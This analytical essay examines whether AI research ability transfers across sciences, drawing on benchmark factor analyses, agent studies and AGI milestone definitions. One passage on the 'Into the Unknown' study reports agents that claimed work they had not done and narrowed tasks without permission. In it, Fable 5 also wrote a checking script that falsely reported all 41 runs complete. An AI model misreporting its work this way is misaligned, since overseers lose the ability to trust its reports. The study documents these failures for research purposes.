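Researchers can control for release date by using it to predict each model's score, then analysing only how far the model falls above or below that prediction. In Krakauer's analysis, this left an average correlation of 0.71 and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that change is wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, but again only one factor was larger than expected by chance. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but a good deal remains unexplained.

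Two models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for model size. By Zhu's account, Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks on a leaderboard of open models fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steeply and reliably with size, while the extra skill specific to GPQA hardly rose at all.

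Whether to subtract the effects of size and date depends on the question. If the one-learner view is right and the learner is the developers' training procedure, a larger or later training run should improve chemistry, law and programming together. The joint rise is then evidence for the view, and subtracting it would discard that evidence. But someone choosing between two current models of similar size wants to know whether the one that is better at programming is also likely to be better at chemistry. For that question, the correlations after subtraction are the right ones to use. They are lower, but still well above zero.

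### One ability or a thousand

Even a correlation that survived every adjustment would not show that models have one mechanism for doing well. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916, and it applies to AI with little change. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 790 of them at random. Any two tests would share about 624 skills, so they would correlate at 624/790, or 0.79. Twelve such tests would produce the same average correlation and the same single factor that Zhu found, even though the tests share only overlapping sets of skills and no general ability.

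Language models' scores in different subjects could easily rise together without a single underlying capacity. Reading a question carefully, doing arithmetic, keeping track of a long argument and recalling facts all help on tests in many subjects, and developers train their models on much the same text. Krakauer therefore separates the finding that scores rise together from the claim that a single capacity causes it. He also cites a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and concluded that the scores show achievement more than intelligence. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one supports the same caution.

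A forecaster may not need to care much whether a model has one ability or a thousand, as long as the same thousand are useful in every field. The difference matters when a field needs skills that the tests don't measure. For example, if Schunn and Anderson had scored the professors in their study only on the general skills, they would have found no difference between the memory researchers and the others.

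### What separate scores for each science would require

Most of these benchmarks consist of questions with known answers or programming tasks that a computer can check. The newer ones set longer tasks, but none of the twelve that Zhu analysed requires a model to choose a research problem, run an investigation over months and defend the result. Few of them test the sciences separately. GPQA gives one score for biology, physics and chemistry together, and Humanity's Last Exam mixes many academic subjects. CritPt comes closest to testing a single science because it covers only physics, but these benchmarks include no equivalent for biology or chemistry.

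Splitting an existing benchmark by subject can leave too few questions to measure ability in each one. GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that most testers use, has 198 questions, only 19 of them in biology. If a model answers 75 per cent of those correctly, the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way. Noise of that size would lower the correlation between biology and physics scores even if the underlying abilities were identical. A useful study would need several hundred questions for each science, from several independent sources, and many models released at about the same time.

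The choice of tests would matter as much as their number. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models, and the models' overall score on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, picture puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. The result comes from ten models, so it is weak evidence. Still, if most standard benchmarks had been picture puzzles, the general factor might have looked quite different.

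Factor analysis also misses skills that every model lacks or every model has mastered, however many questions are asked, because it works on differences between models. Suppose that no current model can tell from a photograph that a cell culture is contaminated. Every model would get the same score on a test of this skill, so the scores would correlate with nothing and researchers would have to drop the test. The remaining tests could then show a single strong factor even though every model lacked a skill that a biologist uses every week.

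Changing a model is a more direct way to find out whether its abilities are connected. Developers could train a model further on chemistry alone and measure whether its biology improves more than it would after the same amount of training on a subject such as tax law. They could also disable the parts of a model that matter most for chemistry questions and measure how much worse it gets at biology. Either experiment would test for a connection between skills within one model, which a comparison of 96 different configurations cannot do.

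## Whether AI research systems carry over from one field to another

In 2025, reviewers for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted one of three papers that the Japanese company Sakana AI had submitted and its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had written. This success in one field doesn't show how the system would handle a problem in another, such as soil science. Benchmark scores can't settle that question, and researchers have only recently begun to give AI systems the same kind of research work in several sciences.

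A system that does worse in a second field may lack knowledge, such as papers or data it has never read. It may lack tools, such as a simulator, a software licence or a laboratory. Or it may have both but lack the judgement to tell which results to trust or which questions are worth asking. The cause matters for forecasting the system's progress, because developers can close some gaps quickly, for example by buying a licence. Researchers can separate the causes by supplying the knowledge and tools and measuring the gap that remains, although part of it may be due to tacit knowledge that nobody knew how to supply.

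### Two systems with wide ambitions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SciAgent*, set out to build a system that would adapt its reasoning to any scientific problem "without domain-specific redesign". A coordinating agent reads each problem, works out its field and difficulty, and sends it to one of four groups of agents, called workers:

- The mathematics worker has one agent that writes a proof, one that improves it and one that reviews it, and they repeat this until the proof has passed a set number of reviews.
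- The physics worker alternates between reasoning, running code and reading diagrams.
- The chemistry worker also has agents that recognise molecules in drawings and check the notation for them.
- The general worker handles easier exam questions.

The same language model, by default Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs all of SciAgent's workers. The coordinator adapts the choice of worker, and each worker adapts how many rounds it needs, but people designed the workers around particular fields. Li and colleagues knew that long proofs fill up the space a model has for text before any feedback is useful, so they gave mathematics its own design. Adding a new field requires someone to build another worker. If that always takes experts about as long as it did before, SciAgent is closer to a collection of specialized systems than to one general capability.

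The system scored 36 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, just above the gold medallists' average of 35.94, and 25.0 out of 30 on the theory problems of that year's physics olympiad, where gold medallists averaged 23.4. (The marks for the parts of one physics problem add up to 0.8 less than its stated total, but the corrected score would still be above the average.) Li and colleagues say that it has not reached gold-medal level in chemistry, and they had no human scores for comparison because the organisers don't publish them. The chemistry problems were written, so the lack of a laboratory can't explain the weaker result. The cause could be gaps in the model's knowledge of chemistry or trouble reading molecular drawings. Giving the chemistry problems to the physics worker would show how much the special design contributes.

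*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a system meant to cover the whole research process, from reading the literature to reviewing the finished paper. Its developers acknowledge that its abilities are confined to AI research, and their explanation involves all three causes. The system has basic records of about 269 million papers from every field, but its full texts come mainly from arXiv, a preprint server where AI researchers post nearly everything and many other scientists post little. Its experiment agent can only run experiments on a computer. The developers also tuned its idea generator for AI topics and its paper reviewer using AI manuscripts.

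OmniScientist proposes adding biomedical papers to its system and connecting it to laboratory robots. These additions would supply knowledge and tools, but the plans don't mention retraining the reviewer. The system might therefore run a sound experiment on soil bacteria and then judge the write-up by the standards of a machine learning conference.

### A shared sense of a good idea

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, drew on 121,640 recent preprints and invited the scientists who wrote them to rate AI-generated ideas about their own research problems. A language model first extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses, and 26 language models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing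 they would be to adopt each one. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. The model gives each idea a score, s, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

probability that the scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

along with a term for how far apart the two ratings were. If A and B have equal scores, the rule gives 50 per cent, and if A is one point ahead it gives 73 per cent. They trained one general model on ratings from all four fields and a separate model for each field. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly, with the field's own model first and the general model second. A guesser would get 50.

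| Field | Share of preprints | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 68% | 69 / 63 | 62 / 57 | 67 / 64 |
| Medicine | 20% | 67 / 62 | 60 / 66 | 66 / 68 |
| Social science | 9% | 64 / 63 | 62 / 62 | 67 / 64 |
| Chemistry | 3% | 60 / 63 | 48 / 59 | 62 / 68 |

In biology the general model did worse on all three qualities, although it had learned from biologists' ratings as well as everyone else's, so biologists must have some tastes that ratings from other fields obscure. In chemistry the general model did better on all three, so the preferences of biologists and doctors help to predict those of chemists. Bao and colleagues conclude that the fields share a common core of judgement and that each adds its own nuances. They think a field's own model does better where ratings are plentiful, while the general model sometimes does better where they are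 scarce.

That explanation fits biology and chemistry better than it fits medicine and social science. Bao and colleagues count medicine as short of data and social science as well supplied, but medicine provided more than twice as many of the preprints. Unless medical scientists were much less likely to reply, there must be another explanation. Medical judgement may resemble biological judgement, which dominates the general model's training, while social scientists may have less in common with biologists and gain more from a model of their own. However, the novelty ratings in medicine don't fit this.

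Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The test used 5,000 pairs of ideas. If chemistry made up 3 per cent of the pairs, as it did of the preprints, it had about 150 pairs, and each chemistry figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. By the same estimate, biology had about 3,400 pairs and a margin of error of less than 2 points, so its result is the most precise in the table.

Even so, the models did about as well as one human judge does at predicting another. Bao and colleagues looked at 46 conferences and found that two reviewers comparing the same pair of papers agreed on which was better 61 per cent of the time. Scientists in different fields also weighed the qualities in much the same way. When an idea's probability of being true rose by one point on a nine-point scale, willingness to adopt it rose by about 0.27 points among social scientists and about 0.33 among biologists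 and medical scientists. Social scientists tolerate risk slightly more, but the difference is too small to amount to a different standard of judgement.

The ideas themselves varied more by field. Social scientists gave the AI's hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce the usual pattern has little to imitate in a field where researchers dispute the basic interpretations. That would be a lack of judgement, but every model also had a weakness that looks more like missing knowledge. The scientists rarely proposed that two things are unrelated, and the models did so even less often. Scientists seldom publish such findings, so the models have few examples to learn from. Most of the 26 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

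### Recognising an advance and expecting one

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested another kind of judgement, about where a field is going. They turned 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields, dated between January 2024 and March 2026, into questions for six models. For some questions, the models chose which of four approaches would solve a problem. For others, they predicted whether a particular result would appear by a certain date, predicted when it would appear, or proposed their own solution to the problem.

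The models' ability to pick the right approach differed a lot between fields. On average they were right 65.4 per cent of the time in environmental science, 64.0 per cent in neuroscience, 63.5 per cent in biology, 53.4 per cent in AI and 48.1 per cent in chemistry. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. But when they judged whether a result would appear, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing in every field, from 46.4 per cent in materials science to 51.6 per cent in medicine.

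The spread in picking approaches seems to reflect separate crafts, since a model that knows how environmental scientists solve problems may not know how chemists do. The even results on feasibility don't establish a general ability, because they show only that the models lack this skill in every field, and we can't tell from a test that every model fails whether the missing skill is one ability or eight. A later model reaching 75 per cent in all eight fields at once would be evidence for a general ability, while reaching it only in medicine would be evidence for separate crafts.

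The questions may not have been equally hard, so the spread isn't clear proof that the fields require separate skills either. Wu and colleagues took the natural science questions from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI questions from lists of popular papers and from leaderboards. A language model wrote the wrong answers, which may have been more plausible in chemistry.

The feasibility questions are also an odd test of feasibility, because the right answer can depend on when a result is published. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain compounds strengthen the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a narrow claim was unlikely to appear by then. It answered yes to an altered version in which the compounds did not strengthen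 the painkilling effects. Both answers were wrong, but its reason for the first was sensible, since a pharmacologist might think the finding feasible and still doubt that anyone would publish it by a given month.

People did better, however, at least on questions about AI. Wu and colleagues gave human participants the same background material as OpenAI's older model GPT-4o for 100 advances, and told them to skip any they recognised. The participants correctly predicted whether a result would appear 73 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and picked the right approach 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent. So the questions can be answered better than by guessing, though the comparison covers one field and a model that was already old.

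Wu and colleagues also tried to separate missing knowledge from weak forecasting. They tested models on 500 advances with no help, with a web search limited to what was public before the model's training data ended, and with an unlimited search. They took the gain from the limited search to measure missing knowledge, and the further gain from the unlimited search to measure weak forecasting. For events after GPT-5.4's training data ended, its score for predicting dates, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.07 with the limited search and by another 0.44 with the unlimited one.

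The small gain from the limited search is good evidence that old papers would not have helped much. The large gain from the unlimited search is less informative, because even an excellent forecaster would do much better if it could look up when the result appeared. The human comparison is better evidence that the models lacked judgement, since the people had the same material.

### One agent in several sciences

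Besides producing ideas and forecasts, agents can now attempt the rest of research. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), Ruoyu Wu, Zengji Tu and colleagues at UniPat AI tested whether one agent could reproduce published results in 12 areas, including antenna design, photonics, computational chemistry, biology and robotics. For each of 93 papers, the agent received the text, a description of what to reproduce, and the simulation software that specialists use. It had to work out the experiment, run it and submit a program that would rerun it from scratch. The testers ran each program again and graded only its output. They compared ten combinations of a model and the software around it.

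The ten configurations averaged 84.3 per cent in computational materials science and 34.1 per cent for radio-frequency filters, although the whole experiment runs on a computer in both areas. Nobody rebuilt the agents between areas, so this is a direct test of transfer, and they carried over unevenly. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1 per cent over all 93 papers and scored above 90 per cent, which the testers counted as a full reproduction, on 13 of them. On 71 of the papers, no configuration scored above 90 per cent.

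Nevertheless, only three configurations led in any of the 12 areas. Astra led in six, and two closely related Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, led in three each. This agrees with the general factor in benchmark scores. But an agent can be the best available in every field and still be useful in only some of them, and someone designing a radio filter would want to know whether it is useful for that.

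The testers supplied the tools, so missing software can't explain the gap, but missing knowledge might. Quantum ESPRESSO, one of the programs for simulating materials, is open source, and models have probably read much of its code and documentation, whereas engineers often design radio hardware with commercial packages such as Ansys HFSS. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and with about eight papers per area, a few hard ones would lower an average a lot.

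The scores for different stages of the work suggest that judgement was a problem too. The configurations averaged about 62 per cent both for setting up the right model and for running it, but 43 per cent for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. In one photonics task, Astra got full marks for running the simulation and 41.9 per cent for validating it. The outsiders in Schraagen's cola study had a similar weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, judged the requirements that needed interpretation, which is a flaw in the grading.

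*ResearchClawBench* (2026) covers ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience, and measures how closely an agent can reproduce a published paper's findings without being given them. The best of seven agents, Claude Code, averaged 21.5, far short of reliable rediscovery. Taking the highest score from any agent on each task raised the average only to 24.6. If the agents had specialised in different sciences, this should have raised it much more. Some of the gain is also luck, because the highest of seven noisy scores tends to overstate ability. But the scores were so low that the benchmark may not have been able to detect specialised strengths.

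Both of these tests used problems that somebody had already solved. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead used 15 research directions that, as far as the scientists who proposed them knew, nobody had published. Ten scientists, most of them at American national laboratories, proposed these directions as follow-ups to their own papers, in areas such as quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. About half had no single score to improve, and the agent had to find out, for example, how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The scientists also specified what a follow-up paper would have to achieve, and the agents were given these conditions in advance.

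Each of nine agents wrote a paper for each direction. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, usually because the paper didn't match the code, its numbers didn't match the logs, or it claimed work the agent had not done.

A paper failed if it missed a single condition. A paper with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 40 separate conditions would meet them all only about 13 per cent of the time. Of the agents' papers, 128 lacked some required file or record. Human scientists might also have failed on paperwork, but Lee and colleagues give no score for them. No paper passed, but the agents did better on the scientific targets alone, which 83 papers missed and 52 did not. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote 15 of the papers and got the highest marks, so its lead over the other agents is less certain than the overall failure.

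The causes are easier to identify here than in most studies. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, as much time as they wanted and, for six of the directions, eight powerful graphics processors. None of the work required a laboratory. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

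In 34 of the 64, the agent saw that it had missed a goal and reported the shortfall without trying another approach, and in 21 it narrowed the task without permission. A careful researcher in any field would avoid these mistakes, and knowing more plasma physics would not have prevented them. They are failures of the kind of general habits that Schunn and Anderson found their professors shared.

Those habits seem to be improving across fields together. All papers by six of the agents failed the honesty check, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 of its 15 papers and the newer Astra on 11. Nobody had to teach Astra honest record-keeping separately for each science. However, Astra did not fully meet the scientists' own success conditions on any of its papers, and it met at least 90 per cent of them on only four.

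### Open-ended research and the enzyme dispute

AI systems can be expected to do their best research in AI itself, because developers have more reason to train for it, the experiments run on computers, and the methods are on the internet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results.

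The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 ran the main tests, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. The agents can't have failed for lack of tools, and they probably didn't lack knowledge, since this is the field that models have read most about. The remaining explanation is poor judgement about how to attack an open question. Skill at one part of research did not carry over to another part within the same field, so a system that writes excellent experiment code may not be able to do the rest of the research.

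Two papers are a small sample, and the authors who graded the answers had their own in mind. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas resembling their own, so an author might mark down a good answer that took a different approach. But in blind peer review, reviewers are overworked and the results depend a lot on chance, and an author is well placed to notice when an answer looks convincing but is flawed. Agents have done better on open problems where a proof can show that the answer is right, as in OpenAI's recent results in pure mathematics.

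Biology, by contrast, offers an apparent success in a field with slow experiments. On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic had said its model Claude helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Anthropic's account is complete, a general model did original work in biology, which would be a stronger sign of breadth than the success of a specialist such as AlphaFold. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude may have started with unpublished findings.

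Both accounts could be true, since a collaborator who knows about unpublished results can still have a good idea. To find out how much Claude added, researchers could give the same model only what was public before the Copenhagen group shared its findings, and see whether it proposed the system. They would also need to know who chose the experiments, who ran them and who decided that the results meant something, because a person who did these things may have supplied the judgement that the agents in the other studies lacked.

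## What "general AI scientist" can mean in a forecast

Anyone who forecasts automated science has to decide which sciences count and how much of the work people may still do. Published milestones differ on both points, so two forecasters who name the same year may expect quite different things. How much of the work people did also remains unclear in the case of the enzyme discovery involving Claude.

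### What the published milestones require

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the two goals more fully and announces that the company has reached the first by its own measurements. An intern does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person days. The automated AI researcher would "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend.

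OpenAI uses "AI researcher" to mean an AI that does research on AI, though the phrase could also mean one that does research of any kind. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions. OpenAI's wording does not require this, so in March 2028 people could agree about what the system can do and still disagree about whether the company has met its target.

The intern's definition names no field, but all of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own research staff. The company sorted its coding agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026 the agents did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even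 a forecast about one field may therefore need a separate date for each phase of the work.

Other milestones cover every field. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050.

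This definition leaves out bench work, and its 90 per cent threshold may leave out other work too. For example, if choosing a problem makes up less than a tenth of a scientist's tasks, a system could pass without being able to choose one. A footnote to the survey gives a looser version, in which the system outperforms the best people on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Researchers are well under 1 per cent of the world's workers, so a system could meet that version without doing any science.

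The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes laboratory and field work, but a thousand specialised machines could meet it as well as a single system could. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2047.

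Respondents who answered a similar question about every occupation did not give a 50 per cent chance until 2116. In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but they had first asked only the occupation group to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have led people to consider the hardest case, which determines when machines can do every job, while the other group may have pictured a typical task.

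The forecasts about mathematics show a sign of this. In the same 2023 survey, as VentureBeat reports, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. But they expected machines to beat people at every task in 24 years. It is odd to expect one of the hardest tasks to take longer than all tasks, though it is not quite a contradiction, because human workers haven't solved the remaining Millennium problems either. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 suggest that 22 years was far too long an estimate for the theorems.

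Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a milestone specific to research. His "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, would automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". It could be one system or a collection, and Karnofsky intended it to be narrower than AGI. He doesn't say which sciences it must cover. Someone could argue that automating AI research, chip design and a few kinds of engineering would be enough, even if fields such as palaeontology were not yet automated.

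King doesn't name any fields either. He defines an AI Scientist as a system that combines existing knowledge with forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and revising its theories, "with a specified degree of autonomy". He also discusses the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and thinks progress is ahead of schedule. Such a discovery in chemistry would not show that the system could make one in medicine.

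### Three readings of "general"

A general AI scientist could be a system that applies one method to whatever subject it meets, one that can learn any field, or one that already performs well in every field. A system can easily have one of these abilities without the others. King's robot Adam carried out the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment, but only on yeast. A system that can learn any field might know nothing about soil at release. A set of 500 specialist programs might cover every science that exists today but be useless in one that began next year.

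| Milestone | Fields it covers | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Not stated; all the evidence comes from AI research | Already performs, on well-defined tasks |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Deep learning and alignment | Already performs, in one field |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | All, apart from physical work | Already performs in every field |
| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | All, including physical work | Already performs in every field |
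| Karnofsky's PASTA | Not stated | Any of the three |
| King's AI Scientist | Not stated | Applies one method |

None of these definitions requires a system to learn a new field, although that is the ability Chollet wants to measure. Karnofsky comes closest when he suggests how people might build PASTA: AI systems could first acquire generic abilities, such as learning from textbooks, and then learn science much as a student does. But a collection of specialist systems that experts built by hand would satisfy his definition just as well.

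The reading affects what to expect after the forecast date. If a system has mastered a method that works everywhere, people should be able to use it in a new field once they supply the facts. If it is a good learner, each new field will take as long as collecting the necessary data. If it already performs in every field, the only delays will be in fields that don't exist yet.

### One ability, several dates

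Even if one ability lies behind research in every field, the fields need not be automated at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research ability is a single quantity, that the best AI system stands at 145 points in January 2027, and that it gains 15 points a year. Suppose also that it can do a professional's work in one field at 160 points, in another at 175 and in another at 200. The date for each field is

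date = January 2027 + (points needed − 145) / 15 years

| Points needed | Date at 15 points a year | Date at 7.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 175 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| 200 | September 2030 | May 2034 |

At the faster rate, the earliest and latest of the three dates are about 2.7 years apart ((200 − 160)/15 ≈ 2.67), even though there is only one ability.

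Unrelated abilities can also arrive on the same date. Suppose skill in chemistry stands at 100 points in January 2027 and gains 30 a year, while skill in history stands at 150 and gains 5. If each needs 160 points, both arrive in January 2029, so a shared date doesn't show that two abilities have a common cause.

If a single ability underlies several fields, a forecaster can use progress in one to update her forecasts for the others. If AI becomes capable in the easiest of the three fields in January 2029 instead of January 2028, the ability must be growing at half the expected rate, and she should move her date for the hardest field later by three years and eight months. If abilities in chemistry and history are unrelated, a delay in chemistry gives her no reason to change her forecast for history.

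Forecasts about "every" field depend heavily on whether science requires one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose two people agree that each of eight sciences has a 50 per cent chance of being automated by 2040. One thinks that automating any of them requires the same amount of a single ability, so she should give a 50 per cent chance that all eight will be automated by then, and the same chance that at least one will. The other thinks the eight are independent, so he should give a chance of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4 per cent, that all will be automated and 99.6 per cent that at least one will. He should therefore expect the first science to be automated sooner than she does, and the last one later. Models' scores in different subjects rise together, but not perfectly, so the truth is probably somewhere between these extremes.

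Sudden improvements can bring the dates when a system becomes capable in different fields closer together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. If a similar change took the invented system from 155 points to 200, it could become capable in all three fields at once. The report also describes trend extrapolations suggesting that models could reach research-level performance across specialised sciences in the next few years, though it says experts disagree about how far and how fast these advances will go.

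Success in AI research might also bring the other dates forward. An automated AI researcher could build better models, which could learn other fields more easily. This kind of feedback loop is Karnofsky's main reason for caring about PASTA, and OpenAI's post likewise treats skill in deep learning as useful for alignment. But research with a better model would still have to wait for a forest to recover or a protein to crystallise, so the loop would shorten delays caused by models' limited ability to learn much more than delays caused by slow data collection.

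### A test with a withheld field

Researchers could test which reading fits a system by having it work in a field its developers had not prepared it for. They would freeze the system's design, give it a fixed amount of data, tools and time, and compare its research with that of specialists. They would also log every hour people spent changing the system and what they changed.

The hard part is withholding a field from a model that has read papers from all of them. Developers could remove a field's literature before training, but this would be expensive, and much of the field would survive in textbooks and neighbouring journals. Testers could instead wait for a field that opens up after the model's training data end, or simulate an invented world, so that nobody could have read the answers. AI Impacts already includes similar tasks in its list of milestones, such as working out the equations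 that govern a virtual world and translating text in a newly found language. However, designers of an invented world will tend to give it short, tidy laws, and BACON did well in worlds like that.

The test would be more informative in three stages:

1. The system gets the field's papers, textbooks and data.
2. It can also run its own experiments, up to a fixed budget.
3. It can also talk to specialists, who may criticise its work but may not alter its design.

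Most of the progress should come in stage 1 if the one-method view is right, in stage 2 if the one-learner view is right, and in stage 3 or only after people rebuild the system if the many-practices view is right. The testers could also give the system a written exam in stage 1. If it passed and still designed poor experiments, missing facts could not be the explanation.

Defenders of the one-learner view could also accept a large gain in stage 3, since human newcomers learn from colleagues too. A system that stopped improving in all three stages, and started again only after experts redesigned it, would count against their view. The patchwork view implies nothing about the stages, but Cartwright's caution is a reason to test several fields.

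The test would also need a second group, made up of experienced scientists from other fields who got the same materials and the same amount of time as the system. If they did as badly as the system, the cause would probably be the materials or the time limit. Judges should not know whose work they are marking, and where possible the testers should check predictions against unpublished results.

Passing tests in a few fields is weak evidence that a system can work in all of them. A system that can handle only 37 per cent of fields would pass in three fields chosen at random about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. By the same one-in-twenty standard, ten passes out of ten rule out only systems that can handle less than about 74 per cent of fields. Testers should draw the fields by lot, since developers would be tempted to pick ones with plenty of data and quick experiments.

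It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole test, but several groups have run parts of it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark compares AI systems with people on games that are new to both, though a game is much simpler than a science. UniPat AI tested the same agents, with fixed tools, in 12 technical areas, but asked them to reproduce published papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues used unpublished questions, but in fields with a large literature, and did not score human scientists on the questions.

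Krenn and Champion propose using simulated worlds to compare different rules for doing science, such as ways of generating hypotheses or choosing experiments. They would score each set of rules by what it discovers in those worlds. If one set won in every world, that would be evidence for a single scientific method, whereas a different winner in each world would support Norton's claim that induction is local. They warn that a set of rules could game the score, and they think it may be better to keep a varied collection of good rules than to pick one winner.

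### When one rough date is enough

Forecasters can reasonably argue that a single rough milestone is better than none. FutureSearch compares several researchers' forecasts using one approximate definition, "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", which lets it show how each person's views have changed even if nobody can say exactly when the milestone would be met. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the late 2024 round, and a 19-year change is informative even if the question is vague.

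More precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is a very definite target. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one by 2040, a quarter of them gave 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The reply holds if the gaps between fields are small compared with the overall uncertainty about the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Those dates are 26 years apart, so a gap of 2.7 years between the easiest field and the hardest would hardly matter, but a gap of 20 years would.

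The wording of the question also has to stay the same between surveys. In 2023, respondents asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given years put the 50 per cent point 34 years away, while those asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level put it 17 years away. A forecaster who switched formats between surveys could mistake this difference for news about AI. The milestone must also depend on research ability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a model could easily meet the definition of AGI used on the forecasting site Metaculus and still be unable to help automate scientific research.

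Whether a rough date is enough also depends on the decision. It is probably enough for a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety research this year. A soil science department deciding whether to take on doctoral students who will graduate in 2031 needs a forecast about soil science, such as "there is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2031 a system on sale to universities will plan and analyse a two-year field trial, with no more than ten hours of help from a soil scientist, and that specialists judging blind will rate its work as highly as a new postdoctoral researcher's".
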